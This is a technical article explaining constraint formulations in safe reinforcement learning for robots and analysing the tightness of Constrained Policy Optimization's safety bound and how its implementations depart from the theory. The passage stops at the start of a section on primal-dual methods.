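# Expected cumulative cost constraints versus state-wise and training-time safety in robot reinforcement learning

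## Costs, limits and the forms a safety constraint can take

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a number called the reward that scores how the task is going, and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. Robots have learned complex skills this way, but the standard method leaves them free to try anything that might raise the reward, which is dangerous on a physical machine. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial arm that, while learning to assemble a new product, could damage itself, the plant around it or the people nearby.

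Safe reinforcement learning adds explicit safety requirements to the learning problem. The most common requirement limits the average total safety cost per episode, and Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is one of the best-known algorithms for it. This limit fits easily into existing training methods, but it is fairly loose, since a robot can satisfy it and still do something dangerous at a particular moment, in an unlucky episode, or early in training. Researchers have proposed several stricter constraints, often under overlapping names, so they need careful definition.

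One example illustrates every form of constraint. A small wheeled robot starts somewhere on a floor and must reach a goal, and it should stay out of several marked hazard zones.

### The constrained Markov decision process

At each time step $t$, the robot is in a state $s_t$ (its position, its speed and the distance to the nearest hazards) and takes an action $a_t$, here a command to the wheels. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state; in current work it is usually a neural network. After each action, the robot enters a new state. The learning algorithm is not given the probabilities of these transitions and can only sample them. A rollout is a run of the policy in the environment, from which the algorithm collects data. An episode is one complete attempt at the task.

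Each step also brings a reward $R$, for instance the distance gained towards the goal. The score of a policy is its expected discounted reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the randomness in the starting position, the choice of actions and the response of the world. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has about 37 percent of its full weight, and all the weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)=100$.

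An engineer could simply subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot enters a hazard zone. But then a short cut through the zone may still pay. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, make this objection with a self-driving car, which should never pass too close to a pedestrian to save travel time. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) therefore keeps safety apart from reward. It adds a cost function $C$ and a cost limit $d$, and the problem becomes

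$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\le d$$

A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that CMDPs are popular in large part because $J_C$ has the same form as $J$, so any method that estimates expected reward can also estimate expected cost.

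The formula leaves two decisions to the engineer, and both affect what the limit means. The first is the cost function. The simplest choice is a cost of 1 for every step inside a hazard zone and 0 elsewhere, so the undiscounted total is the number of steps the robot spends in hazards. A graded cost also measures how severe each violation is. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) uses a function $h$ that is positive wherever the robot violates the constraint, and sets the cost to $h$ there and to zero elsewhere. *MDPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the mostly binary costs in ReDMan, a benchmark of simulated robot-hand tasks, with continuous ones to give the learner a denser signal.

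The other decision is whether to discount costs, and by how much. Discounting makes less sense for hazards than for rewards. At $\gamma=0.99$, a collision at step 200 counts for about 13 percent as much as a collision at the start, though it does the same damage. For this reason, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) set $\gamma=1$ in the probability constraints of *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*. Papers also define the limit differently, so a value from one may not mean the same thing in another. In *TRC*, for example, Kim and Oh (2023) write the right-hand side as $d/(1-\gamma)$, which makes $d$ something like an average cost per step.

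### How a trust-region method changes a policy

CPO does not solve this problem in one go. It holds a current policy, the iterate, and improves it round after round. In each round the robot runs the current iterate, and the algorithm estimates from the rollouts which actions did better than usual. The exact form of "better than usual" is the advantage function:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

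Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards under the policy $\pi$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the robot first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. Subtracting $V^{\pi}(s)$ from $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ gives the advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average in that state. The same subtraction with cost in place of reward gives the cost advantage $A_C$, which is positive when the action has a higher expected cost than the policy's average. Suppose the robot is at the edge of a hazard zone, where its policy has an expected future cost of 2. If driving straight ahead first would raise that to 3, that action has a cost advantage of +1.

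Advantages also give the cost of an entire new policy $\pi'$, through an identity that Achiam and colleagues take from earlier work:

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

The symbol $\rho_{\pi'}$ stands for the states that the new policy visits, with later visits weighted less, but the data come from the old policy. For example, a robot that has always driven round the left side of a hazard has no rollouts from the right side. Trust-region methods use the old policy's states instead and keep the new policy close enough to the old one that the substitution introduces little error.

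Their measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in a single state is

$$D_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)[s]=\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. If the current policy turns left at a fork half the time, a new policy that turns left 55 percent of the time has a divergence of about 0.005, and one that turns left 90 percent of the time has about 0.37. The trust region contains every policy whose divergence from the current policy, averaged over the states that the current policy visits, is at most a chosen limit $\delta$. Because this is an average, a policy in the region may still behave very differently from the current one in states that the robot seldom reaches.

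The CPO update puts these pieces together. Among the policies $\pi$ in the trust region around the iterate $\pi_k$, it looks for the one with the highest average reward advantage whose predicted cost stays within the limit:

$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d$$

The prediction can be wrong, so the true expected cost may exceed $d$. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on this excess, called the slack.

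### What a constraint limits, and how surely

Three questions sort the constraints in this literature: which quantity has the limit, with what certainty the limit must hold, and for which policies.

In each episode, the robot incurs a sequence of costs $C_0, C_1, \dots, C_H$, where $H$ is the last step. A limit can apply to each $C_t$ separately, to the discounted total $G=\sum_t\gamma^t C_t$, or to the largest single-step cost $M=\max_t C_t$, called the maximum state-wise cost. All of these vary from episode to episode, so a constraint must also specify how to account for that variation. Most of the named forms differ mainly in how they do this.

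The mildest rule limits the mean. Limiting the mean total cost gives the expected cumulative cost constraint of the CMDP, $\mathbb{E}[G]\le d$. Limiting the mean cost of each step gives the expected per-step constraint, $\mathbb{E}[C_t]\le w$ for every $t$, where $w$ is the limit for a single step. Limiting the mean cost of the worst step gives the expected maximum constraint, $\mathbb{E}[M]\le w$. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, define both single-step versions but treat the expected maximum as a rewriting of the per-step mean, as do Zhou and colleagues. The two are not equivalent. If a robot enters a hazard exactly once, at a uniformly random step of a 100-step episode, and incurs a cost of 1, its expected cost is 0.01 at every step but its expected maximum is 1. The expected maximum constraint is stricter, so substituting it errs on the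 safe side, but "state-wise constraint in expectation" can mean either one, and readers need to check which a paper uses.

A limit on the mean cost does not limit how much the cost varies. Kim and Oh point out that two policies with the same mean cost can fail at different rates if one of them varies more. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) makes the related point that a policy with a small expected cost can still have a real probability of producing an unsafe trajectory. The direct remedy is a chance constraint, which bounds that probability. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the robot to stay inside a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$ (a different $\delta$ from the size of the trust region). Chow and colleagues bound the probability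 that the cumulative cost reaches a threshold, and Zhao, Li and colleagues apply the same idea to the maximum state-wise cost.

A chance constraint limits how often things go wrong and ignores how badly. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the severity into account. Fix a fraction $\beta$, say 5 percent. The value at risk is the cost that only the worst 5 percent of episodes exceed, and the CVaR is the average cost within those worst episodes. Over 200 test episodes it would be the mean of the ten most costly. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, give the general definition for any random cost $X$:

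$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\beta}(X)=\inf_{z}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[z+\frac{\max(X-z,\,0)}{\beta}\Big]$$

At $\beta=1$, the worst fraction includes every episode, so CVaR is the ordinary mean, as *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions* (2020) notes. As $\beta$ falls towards 0, CVaR approaches the worst case. Kim and Oh use $\alpha$ for the worst fraction, while Chow and colleagues use it for the confidence level, so a value of 0.05 in one paper corresponds to 0.95 in the other.

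The strictest form is the hard constraint, which requires $C_t\le w$ at every step with certainty. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many real requirements have this form. For example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface, and a low average number of dropped glasses does not meet that requirement. Zhao, Li and colleagues consider it impractical to demand certainty of a learned policy in a random environment, because the maximum cost may have no upper bound, so they require only high probability. Akella and colleagues object that hard constraints can limit a robot's usefulness, since a rescue robot that plans only for the worst case may find no path through the rubble.

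### Which constraint implies which

If costs are never negative, several of these constraints imply others. The table lists the implications that hold for every policy, where $w$, $d$, $\beta$ and $x$ are fixed numbers.

| If a policy satisfies | then it also satisfies | provided that | Does the reverse hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint: every $C_t\le w$, with certainty | Expected maximum $\le w$, and zero probability of exceeding $w$ | always | Not from the expected maximum |
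| Expected maximum $\le w$ | Expected cost $\le w$ at every step | always | No |
| Expected cost $\le w$ at every step | Expected discounted total $\le d$ | $w\,(1-\gamma^{H+1})/(1-\gamma)\le d$ | No |
| Expected number of hazard steps $\le\beta$ | Probability of any hazard step $\le\beta$ | there is no discounting | No |
| $\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(X)\le x$ | Probability that $X$ exceeds $x$ is at most $\beta$ | always | No |
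| $\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(X)\le x$ | Expected $X\le x$ | always | Only at $\beta=1$ |

The condition in the third row comes from Zhao, Chen and colleagues and is the per-step limit summed over the episode with discount weights. For episodes without a fixed end it becomes $w\le(1-\gamma)d$, which Zhou and colleagues derive using the expected maximum instead of the per-step mean. This condition is severe. Zhou and colleagues' experiments use a cumulative limit of 35, a single-step limit of 1 and $\gamma=0.998$. The single-step limit would have to be 0.07 or lower to guarantee the cumulative one, so their algorithm has to enforce both.

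The fourth row connects the CMDP to probabilities. Wachi and colleagues prove it with Boole's inequality, by which the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Here that sum is the expected number of hazard steps. A designer who wants at most a 1 percent chance of a hazard can therefore run an ordinary expected-cost algorithm with a limit of 0.01. This limit can be stricter than the target requires. A policy that enters a hazard in one episode out of 200, and then stays there for ten steps, meets the 1 percent target, but its expected cost is 0.05, five times the limit. Mestres and colleagues accordingly describe the two formulations as related but not equivalent. Discounting weakens the link further, because a hazard step at time $t$ then adds only $\gamma^t$ to the expected cost, and the bound on the probability grows by a factor of up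 to $\gamma^{-H}$.

Wachi and colleagues also prove that a cumulative constraint can be turned into a per-step one, which seems to contradict the table. Their construction tracks the remaining safety budget. If the robot may accumulate a cost of 5 and has used up 3, its limit for the next step is 2 (discounting complicates the arithmetic but not the idea). This works well when the total must stay below the limit in every episode, since the robot can include the remaining budget in its state. When the constraint is on the expected total, however, the per-step limits become averages of the remaining budget under the same policy they are meant to constrain, so an engineer cannot fix them in advance. With fixed limits, satisfying the per-step constraints implies satisfying the cumulative one, but not the reverse.

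With a binary cost, the maximum over an episode is 1 if the robot ever enters a hazard and 0 otherwise. The expected maximum is therefore the probability of a violation, and limiting it to 0.01 gives a 1 percent chance constraint. This equivalence does not hold for graded costs. A cumulative limit amounts to a hard constraint only when it is exactly zero ($d=0$), because non-negative costs can average zero only if the cost is zero at every step, except with probability zero.

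CVaR is computationally useful because, in optimisation problems where the constraint is convex in the decision variables, it gives the tightest convex condition that still guarantees a chance constraint. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) restates this known result. Neural-network policies do not give convex problems, so for them the result is more an analogy than a theorem. The implication in the fifth row does not require convexity, so it still holds for these policies.

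### Which policies the limit covers

Everything so far concerns one fixed policy, but training produces a long sequence of them. A guarantee can cover only the final policy, every intermediate policy, or every action the robot takes while it learns. Zhao, He and colleagues divide methods for state-wise safety into those that provide safety after convergence and those that provide safety during training. The first group allows unsafe policies during training as long as the final one is feasible, meaning that it satisfies the constraint, while the second requires every intermediate policy to be feasible.

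Under a hard constraint, a feasible policy never takes the robot over the limit, so if every iterate is feasible, every action during training is safe. Under any weaker form, a feasible iterate can still take unsafe actions. For example, an iterate that enters a hazard in one episode out of a hundred satisfies a 1 percent chance constraint, but 10,000 training episodes at that rate will contain about a hundred entries. The strength of a claim that constraints hold "throughout training" therefore depends on the form of constraint that each iterate meets.

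Researchers can disagree even about what counts as a guarantee. Achiam and colleagues present CPO as the first general method that guarantees near-satisfaction of the constraints at every iteration. Wachi and colleagues, in their table of algorithms, list CPO as having no theoretical safety guarantee, either during training or after convergence. They do not explain why, but it is probably because CPO guarantees only near-satisfaction and the update that the computer runs only approximates the one in the proof.

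Training also gives certainty a second meaning. The result of Mestres and colleagues involves two separate probabilities. The first is part of the constraint and limits how often a given policy may leave the safe set. The second is the chance that unlucky rollouts during training cause some iterate to exceed its limit by more than a stated margin. This second probability grows with the number of updates, and keeping it small does not reduce the first.

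The usual way to cover every action is a safety filter, which checks each action the policy proposes and replaces an unsafe one before the robot executes it. The filter must be able to tell which actions are unsafe, but a robot at the start of training has not yet learned this. Zhao, Chen and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation and say that without prior knowledge of how the robot and its surroundings move, no method can guarantee hard state-wise safety during training.

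## What the proof behind Constrained Policy Optimization covers

CPO's theorem allows the expected cost of each iterate to exceed the limit $d$ by some slack. How useful the guarantee is depends on the size of the slack and on how closely the training code follows the update in the proof.

### Predicting a new policy's cost from old rollouts

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) points out that rollouts of the current policy are not enough to calculate a candidate policy's expected cost. Running every candidate to measure its cost would take far too long, and some candidates would be unsafe, so CPO predicts the cost from the states the current policy visited.

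A small example shows where the prediction goes wrong. Suppose the wheeled robot makes two decisions per episode. It first passes a hazard on the left or the right, and its current policy goes right in 10 percent of episodes. When it goes right, it then cuts the corner through the hazard 10 percent of the time, at a cost of 1. The left side has no hazards, so the expected cost, ignoring discounting, is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

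A candidate policy doubles both probabilities, so its true expected cost is 0.04. CPO's prediction starts from the current policy's cost of 0.01 and adds the effect of each change separately. Going right more often adds 0.01 at the old rate of corner-cutting, and cutting the corner more often adds another 0.01 at the old rate of going right, so the prediction is 0.03. The missing 0.01 is the combined effect of the two changes. The candidate reaches the right side in an extra 10 percent of episodes, and its average cost advantage there is 0.1. Because the error is a product of two changes, it shrinks quickly as the candidate gets closer to the current policy, and halving both changes cuts it to a quarter.

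### From the prediction error to a bound

The same product appears in the general case. Write $\bar A(s)$ for the new policy's average cost advantage in state $s$, measured against the old policy. The true cost differs from the prediction by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\big(\rho_{\pi'}(s)-\rho_{\pi}(s)\big)\,\bar A(s)$$

The first factor is the change in how often the robot visits a state, and the second is how much better or worse the new policy acts there. Achiam and colleagues bound the two factors separately. They bound the second by its largest absolute value in any state, $\epsilon=\max_s|\bar A(s)|$, which is 0.1 in the example.

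The first factor takes more work. They measure the difference between the two policies in a state by the total variation distance, $D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]=\tfrac12\sum_a|\pi'(a|s)-\pi(a|s)|$. A distance of 0.07 means that the policies could share random choices so as to act alike 93 percent of the time, but no more than that. After one different action, the robot may be somewhere else for the rest of the episode, so a single difference can affect every later step. Adding up those later steps with their discount weights gives

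$$\sum_s|\rho_{\pi'}(s)-\rho_\pi(s)|\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big]$$

This inequality was new in the CPO paper. Earlier bounds used the largest distance in any state, which an algorithm cannot find from samples. The new one needs only the average over states that the old policy visits. Putting the pieces together gives the paper's Corollary 2, which holds for any two policies:

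$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\Big[A_C^\pi(s,a)+\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets is CPO's prediction and the second is the worst-case error. Achiam and colleagues call their bounds tight only in the sense that both sides are zero when the two policies are identical.

Trust-region methods limit the KL divergence, so the proof has one more step. Pinsker's inequality states that $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$ in each state. By Jensen's inequality, an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, so an average KL divergence of at most $\delta$ implies an average total variation distance of at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. For $\delta=0.01$, that is about 0.07. Substituting this into Corollary 2, and using the fact that the update keeps the predicted cost at or below $d$, gives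 Proposition 2:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\pi_{k+1}$ is the new policy, $d$ the cost limit, $\delta$ the size of the trust region and $\gamma$ the discount factor. $\epsilon$ is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state, relative to the current policy $\pi_k$. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ converts a per-step average into a discounted total, and the other reflects how long a changed action can affect the robot's state.

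Achiam and colleagues write out the proof only for finite sets of states and actions, whereas a robot's positions and motor commands are continuous. This gap is probably minor, since the argument should carry over with integrals in place of sums under mild conditions.

### The update that meets the limit and the update that CPO uses

Corollary 2 also leads to a stricter update. It keeps the worst-case error inside the constraint as a penalty:

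$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]+\beta_k\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)}\le d$$

The bar over $D_{KL}$ marks the average over visited states. If the coefficient $\beta_k$ is at least $\sqrt2\,\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, the left-hand side of the inequality is at least as large as the true expected cost of $\pi$, so the true expected cost of any policy that satisfies the inequality stays within the limit. The update always has a solution when the current policy is feasible, because keeping that policy adds neither cost nor penalty. So if training starts from a feasible policy, every later policy is feasible. A matching penalty on the reward side ensures that expected reward never falls.

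Achiam and colleagues do not use this update in practice because the penalties are so large for discount factors near 1 that the steps may be very small. Suppose that $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon$ could be as large as 0.07, and the current policy's expected cost is 1 below the limit. Then $\beta_k$ is about 980, and even a candidate with no predicted rise in cost can have a KL divergence of at most about 0.000001, one ten-thousandth of the usual $\delta=0.01$. The engineer would also need an upper limit on $\epsilon$ before the algorithm had chosen the new policy.

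CPO therefore drops the penalty and instead limits the divergence to $\delta$, which allows larger steps but introduces the slack. Later algorithms make the same tradeoff, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as standard practice in trust-region methods. In *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first derive an update that includes the divergence terms and prove that it never increases the constraint violation. They then replace those terms with a trust region because the exact update may take very small steps.

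The slack does not accumulate across CPO updates, because Proposition 2 defines it relative to the fixed limit $d$ rather than the previous iterate's cost. Suppose the limit is 10 and the slack is at most 3 at every update. One update might produce an iterate with a true cost of 13. The next update starts from that measured cost, and the policy it produces must have a predicted cost of 10 or less. The prediction may again be wrong by 3, but the true cost still cannot exceed 13. The paper's reward guarantee instead limits how far reward can fall below the previous iterate's reward, so in the worst case those losses do add up.

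This argument holds only if the current cost is measured accurately and the trust region contains a policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. The current policy may be over the limit, as in the example, but if no policy in the trust region is predicted to bring the cost back to 10, the update has no solution and Proposition 2 does not apply.

### How large the slack is

With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the slack is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 under any policy. Once $\epsilon$ passes about 0.07, the bound in Proposition 2 is above 100 whatever the cost limit, so it rules out no policy. With a limit of 25, the threshold is about 0.054.

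A small policy change can produce an $\epsilon$ of 0.07. For example, a robot at the edge of a hazard zone might currently drive straight ahead half the time, with a cost advantage of +1, and turn away the other half, with a cost advantage of −1. A new policy that drives straight ahead 53.5 percent of the time has an average cost advantage of 0.07 in that state, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0025. Because $\epsilon$ is a maximum over all states, one such state is enough to make it at least 0.07, even if the robot hardly ever reaches that state.

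The settings in the CPO paper make the bound even weaker. The paper uses $\gamma=0.995$ and $\delta=0.01$, which give a slack of about $5{,}600\,\epsilon$, with cost limits between 0.1 and 10. In its Point-Gather task, a simulated robot collects apples among eight bombs, each with a cost of 1, under a limit of 0.1. The total cost cannot exceed 8, so the bound is uninformative once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.0014. Episodes in this task last 15 steps, but in the formula a changed action can affect the robot for around 200 steps.

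Part of this looseness is avoidable. Each $\rho$ is a probability distribution, so the total shift in visits, $\sum_s|\rho_{\pi'}(s)-\rho_\pi(s)|$, cannot exceed 2. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the inequality in the proof allows it to reach 14. Using 2 instead gives a slack of $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $200\,\epsilon$, which is seven times smaller than the proof's slack and holds without any trust region. At this discount factor, the trust region improves on the simpler bound only if $\delta$ is below about 0.0002. Even the smaller slack is large compared with typical limits. At $\epsilon=0.07$, it would allow a cost of 24 under a limit of 10.

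The table gives both versions for $\delta=0.01$ and costs between 0 and 1 per step. The last column assumes a limit close to zero.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Slack in Proposition 2 | Slack with the shift in visits capped at 2 | Largest possible total cost | Proposition 2 is uninformative above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $13\,\epsilon$ | $20\,\epsilon$ | 10 | $\epsilon=0.79$ |
| 0.99 | $1{,}400\,\epsilon$ | $200\,\epsilon$ | 100 | $\epsilon=0.071$ |
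| 0.995 | $5{,}600\,\epsilon$ | $400\,\epsilon$ | 200 | $\epsilon=0.036$ |
| 0.999 | $141{,}000\,\epsilon$ | $2{,}000\,\epsilon$ | 1,000 | $\epsilon=0.0071$ |

A smaller trust region would tighten the bound. Tangri and Calliess note that their own bound, which depends on the discount factor in the same way, loosens as $\gamma$ approaches 1 unless $\delta$ shrinks to match. For a fixed $\epsilon$, raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 requires a $\delta$ about 10,000 times smaller to keep the same slack. The requirement is milder in practice because $\epsilon$ also shrinks as the two policies get closer. For small steps, $\epsilon$ falls roughly in proportion to $\sqrt\delta$, so the slack falls roughly in proportion to $\delta$.

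A weak bound does not show that the policies themselves are unsafe. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) shows that the reward version of the bound goes to minus infinity as $\gamma$ approaches 1, even though the change in average reward per step stays finite, and derives bounds that do not diverge. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) also finds that the discounted guarantee becomes trivial, and develops a separate bound for average reward. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) adds constraints to the average-reward setting with an algorithm called ACPO, which has its own worst-case violation bound.

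Another way to reduce the slack is to change the shape of the trust region. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) adds a barrier term to the divergence, and this term grows to infinity as a policy's expected cost approaches the limit. The barrier uses part of the allowance $\delta$, and only the rest enters the violation bound, so the slack is never larger than CPO's. As the barrier's weight shrinks towards zero, the update approaches CPO's. If the divergence could be calculated exactly, every policy after a safe start would be safe. But the barrier depends on the new policy's true cost, which the algorithm has to predict from old rollouts, much as CPO does.

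### From the theorem to running code

Proposition 2 assumes an exact solution to the CPO update, which is impractical to compute for a neural network with thousands of parameters. CPO solves a simpler problem instead. Let $x$ be the change in the network's parameters, $g$ the gradient of the predicted reward, $b$ the gradient of the predicted cost, and $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ the amount by which the current iterate exceeds the limit. The program then solves

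$$\max_x\; g^{T}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{T}x\le0,\qquad \tfrac12x^{T}Hx\le\delta$$

CPO approximates the reward and cost as linear functions and the KL divergence as a quadratic, with $H$ as its matrix of second derivatives. The quadratic term is the first nonzero one because the divergence and its slope are both zero at the current policy. The solution has the form $x=\frac1\lambda H^{-1}(g-\nu b)$, where $\nu$ weights the cost gradient $b$ against the reward gradient $g$, and $\lambda$ sets the length of the step. With a single constraint, $\nu$ and $\lambda$ have explicit formulas. $H$ is too large to invert, so CPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ by repeatedly multiplying vectors by $H$.

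The CPO code in OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, first compares the excess $c$ with the largest change in cost predicted anywhere in the trust region. Suppose that change is 2. If the iterate is 3 below the limit, the code treats the whole region as safe and takes an ordinary reward step with no constraint. If the iterate is 3 above the limit, the code treats the whole region as unsafe and takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. If the iterate is within 2 of the limit, the code solves the constrained problem. Milosevic and colleagues attribute part of CPO's tendency to overshoot to this design, since the constraint has no effect until the iterate is already close to the limit.

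#### Estimates from samples

CPO estimates every quantity in the simplified problem from rollouts, and Proposition 2 assumes that these estimates are exact. Tangri and Calliess state that this assumption applies to both the CPO paper and their own bounds. Milosevic and colleagues say that CPO's guarantee holds with infinitely many samples.

The errors can be large compared with the limit. In Achiam and colleagues' Ant-Gather task, each batch contains 100,000 steps and episodes last up to 500 steps, so a batch may contain only about 200 episodes. The limit is 0.2. If one episode in five collects one bomb and the rest collect none, the measured average has a standard error of about 0.028, or 14 percent of the limit, not counting any error in the gradients.

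Errors in estimating the cost gradient can also be dangerous. CPO estimates advantages with a second neural network and a smoothing parameter that limits how far ahead the estimate relies on sampled costs. In the more complex simulated robots, Achiam and colleagues found that setting this parameter to 1, which means no smoothing, greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps. Overestimating the gradient makes a small policy change appear to reduce cost more than it really will. They chose 0.5 for those tasks after trying three values, a choice the theorem doesn't help with.

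In the CPO formula, the predicted change in total cost is the average cost advantage divided by $1-\gamma$. OmniSafe's CPO code omits this division, yet it compares the average with the amount by which cost per episode exceeds the limit. Unless another part of the library rescales the advantages, the predicted change is about 100 times too small at $\gamma=0.99$. The code would then classify the whole trust region as safe, or as unsafe, more often than the theory does.

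#### Checking the proposed step

Because the straight-line approximation may be inaccurate over a full step, CPO checks the proposed step with a backtracking line search. The OmniSafe library tries the full step first. It recalculates the predicted cost and the KL divergence for the actual new network, and in most cases the predicted reward as well. If any test fails, it shortens the step to 80 percent of its length and tries again, up to 20 times. If every attempt fails, the robot keeps its old policy. The FSRL library also shortens the step to 80 percent of its length each time, with at most 10 backtracks and a default KL limit of 0.01.

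The line search catches errors from the linear and quadratic approximations. It cannot catch sampling errors, because it reuses the same rollouts, or detect that the new policy will visit different states, which is the source of the slack. When the current policy is over the cost limit, OmniSafe's line search requires only that the predicted cost not rise, which is weaker than the constraint in the theorem. A step can therefore pass the test and leave the predicted cost above $d$, and Proposition 2 then does not apply to the new policy.

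#### Recovering from an infeasible policy

If the trust region contains no policy with an acceptable predicted cost, CPO takes a recovery step:

$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{T}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b$$

This step ignores reward and moves to the edge of the approximate trust region in the direction that reduces predicted cost fastest. A line search follows, as before. Achiam and colleagues justify this direction as the limit of the ordinary update's direction as the overlap between the trust region and the feasible policies shrinks to nothing.

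Recovery may be needed from the first round, because a newly initialised neural network may already exceed the cost limit. Sun and colleagues name both initialisation and approximation errors as causes of infeasible policies. Proposition 2 does not cover recovery steps. Corollary 2 still bounds the new policy's true cost, but only relative to the current policy's, so even an exact step that lowers the predicted cost may raise the true cost by as much as the slack. Over several recovery steps, these increases could in principle add up.

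*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) handles this case differently, with an algorithm (PCPO) that first takes a step to improve reward and then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint. PCPO does have a worst-case bound for an infeasible start, which OmniSafe's *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* page reproduces. The bound replaces $\delta$ in the slack with $\delta$ plus a term that grows with the square of the current violation, because returning to the limit may require a larger policy change.

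Milosevic and colleagues keep CPO's recovery step but found that their method could get stuck at the cost limit after an unsafe start. Their method therefore keeps reducing cost to 80 percent of the limit before it optimizes reward again.

#### Cost shaping as a safety margin

Because of these approximations, Achiam and colleagues recommend a margin of safety. They replace the cost $C$ with $C^+=C+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is never negative. In most of their tasks, $\Delta$ is the estimated probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. A small neural network learns this probability during training. The extra cost also gives the algorithm an earlier signal, because it rises as the robot approaches a hazard, before any violation.

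Proposition 2, applied to the larger cost $C^+$, bounds the true expected cost by $d$, minus the expected discounted total of $\Delta$, plus the slack for $C^+$. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) proves a bound of this form for MICE, a related method that adds an intrinsic cost. Proposition 2 guarantees the limit only if the total added cost is at least as large as the slack. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.07$, the slack is about 98, so a margin that covered it would rule out almost all behaviour. Cost shaping is therefore a practical correction, and the theorem does not ensure that it is large enough. The correction also depends on the learned predictor, which can assign a low probability to danger where the robot has little experience.

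### How primal-dual methods differ

The main alternative to CPO also puts a price on cost, but adjusts it gradually. A primal-dual, or Lagrangian, method trains the policy to maximise reward minus $\nu$ times cost. After each round, it updates the price, called the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\nu_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\nu_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big)$$

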